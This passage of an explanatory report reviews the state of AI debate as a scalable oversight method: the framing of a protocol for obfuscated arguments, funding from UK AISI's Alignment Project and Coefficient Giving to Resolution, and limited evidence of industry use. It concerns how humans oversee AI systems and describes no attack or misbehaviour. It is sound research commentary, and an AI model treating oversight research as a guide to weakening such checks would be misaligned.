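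This is more cautious than the sketch, which stated a belief that the new protocol "evades" the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used "mitigate" in the abstract of their paper on the protocol, and added that the protocol needs stability. Irving may have been speaking loosely in June, but his answer fits his earlier agreement with Barnes that the protocol shouldn't change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments.

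### Money and staff

Funding for theoretical safety research has grown quickly, but it is a poor measure of confidence in debate. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when the first 60 grants were announced.

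Theorists could apply to the fund for money to improve debate protocols. UK AISI described these protocols as "among the most promising candidates" for scalable oversight, but said all of them were insufficient in at least some way. Many of the fund's questions were about debate, but UK AISI warned applicants not to read this as a ranking, since it mostly reflected what its own teams had worked on. The three projects it highlighted were about an AI system that weighs the reliability of its sources, the economics of incentives, and more predictable training methods. None of them is a debate protocol, though the first does pair a component that proposes hypotheses with one that checks them.

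OpenAI, where debate began, gave £5.6 million of the total. This is weak evidence of its view of debate, because OpenAI had no influence on which projects received the money. AISI had planned to open another round in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme that year as unlikely.

By then Irving, Pfau and other members of AISI's alignment team had left for Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent. In July Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Of this, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution hiring well enough and needing the computing power. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety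 grant yet".

Debate was the centre of the AISI team's first agenda, but it is a small part of Resolution's. The founders listed five research areas that excited them, and debate appears in one, alongside amplification and another proposal. They described their plan as a set of bets "all of which could fail", and wrote that debate would be useless if its safe equilibria exist but practical training can't reach them. Irving told Reed that everything the organisation was trying was "a bank shot", a billiards shot that has to bounce off a cushion first. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, but it hasn't said how many will work on debate.

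The researcher most committed to debate now has far more money than before and is spreading it across many methods. He said he is doing this because superintelligence may be only two or three years away and nobody knows which approach will succeed, a reason unrelated to debate's merits.

### Is anyone using it?

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) reported no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Google DeepMind's results from August don't contradict this, because the team presented them as research to build on.

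The lack of documentation is only moderate evidence that nobody uses debate, since AI companies disclose little about how they train their best models. The answer also depends on what counts as using debate. Irving told Reed that the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all combine training a model's character, close monitoring and "some version of scalable oversight". He believes that companies have trained models against their own critiques since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but he hasn't worked at one during that time and said he didn't know for certain.

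If he is right, companies are using self-critique, the part of debate he was already "pretty confident" about in 2022. The original proposal also called for long, recursive exchanges, but Irving said that when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy declines and the exchange breaks down after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours.
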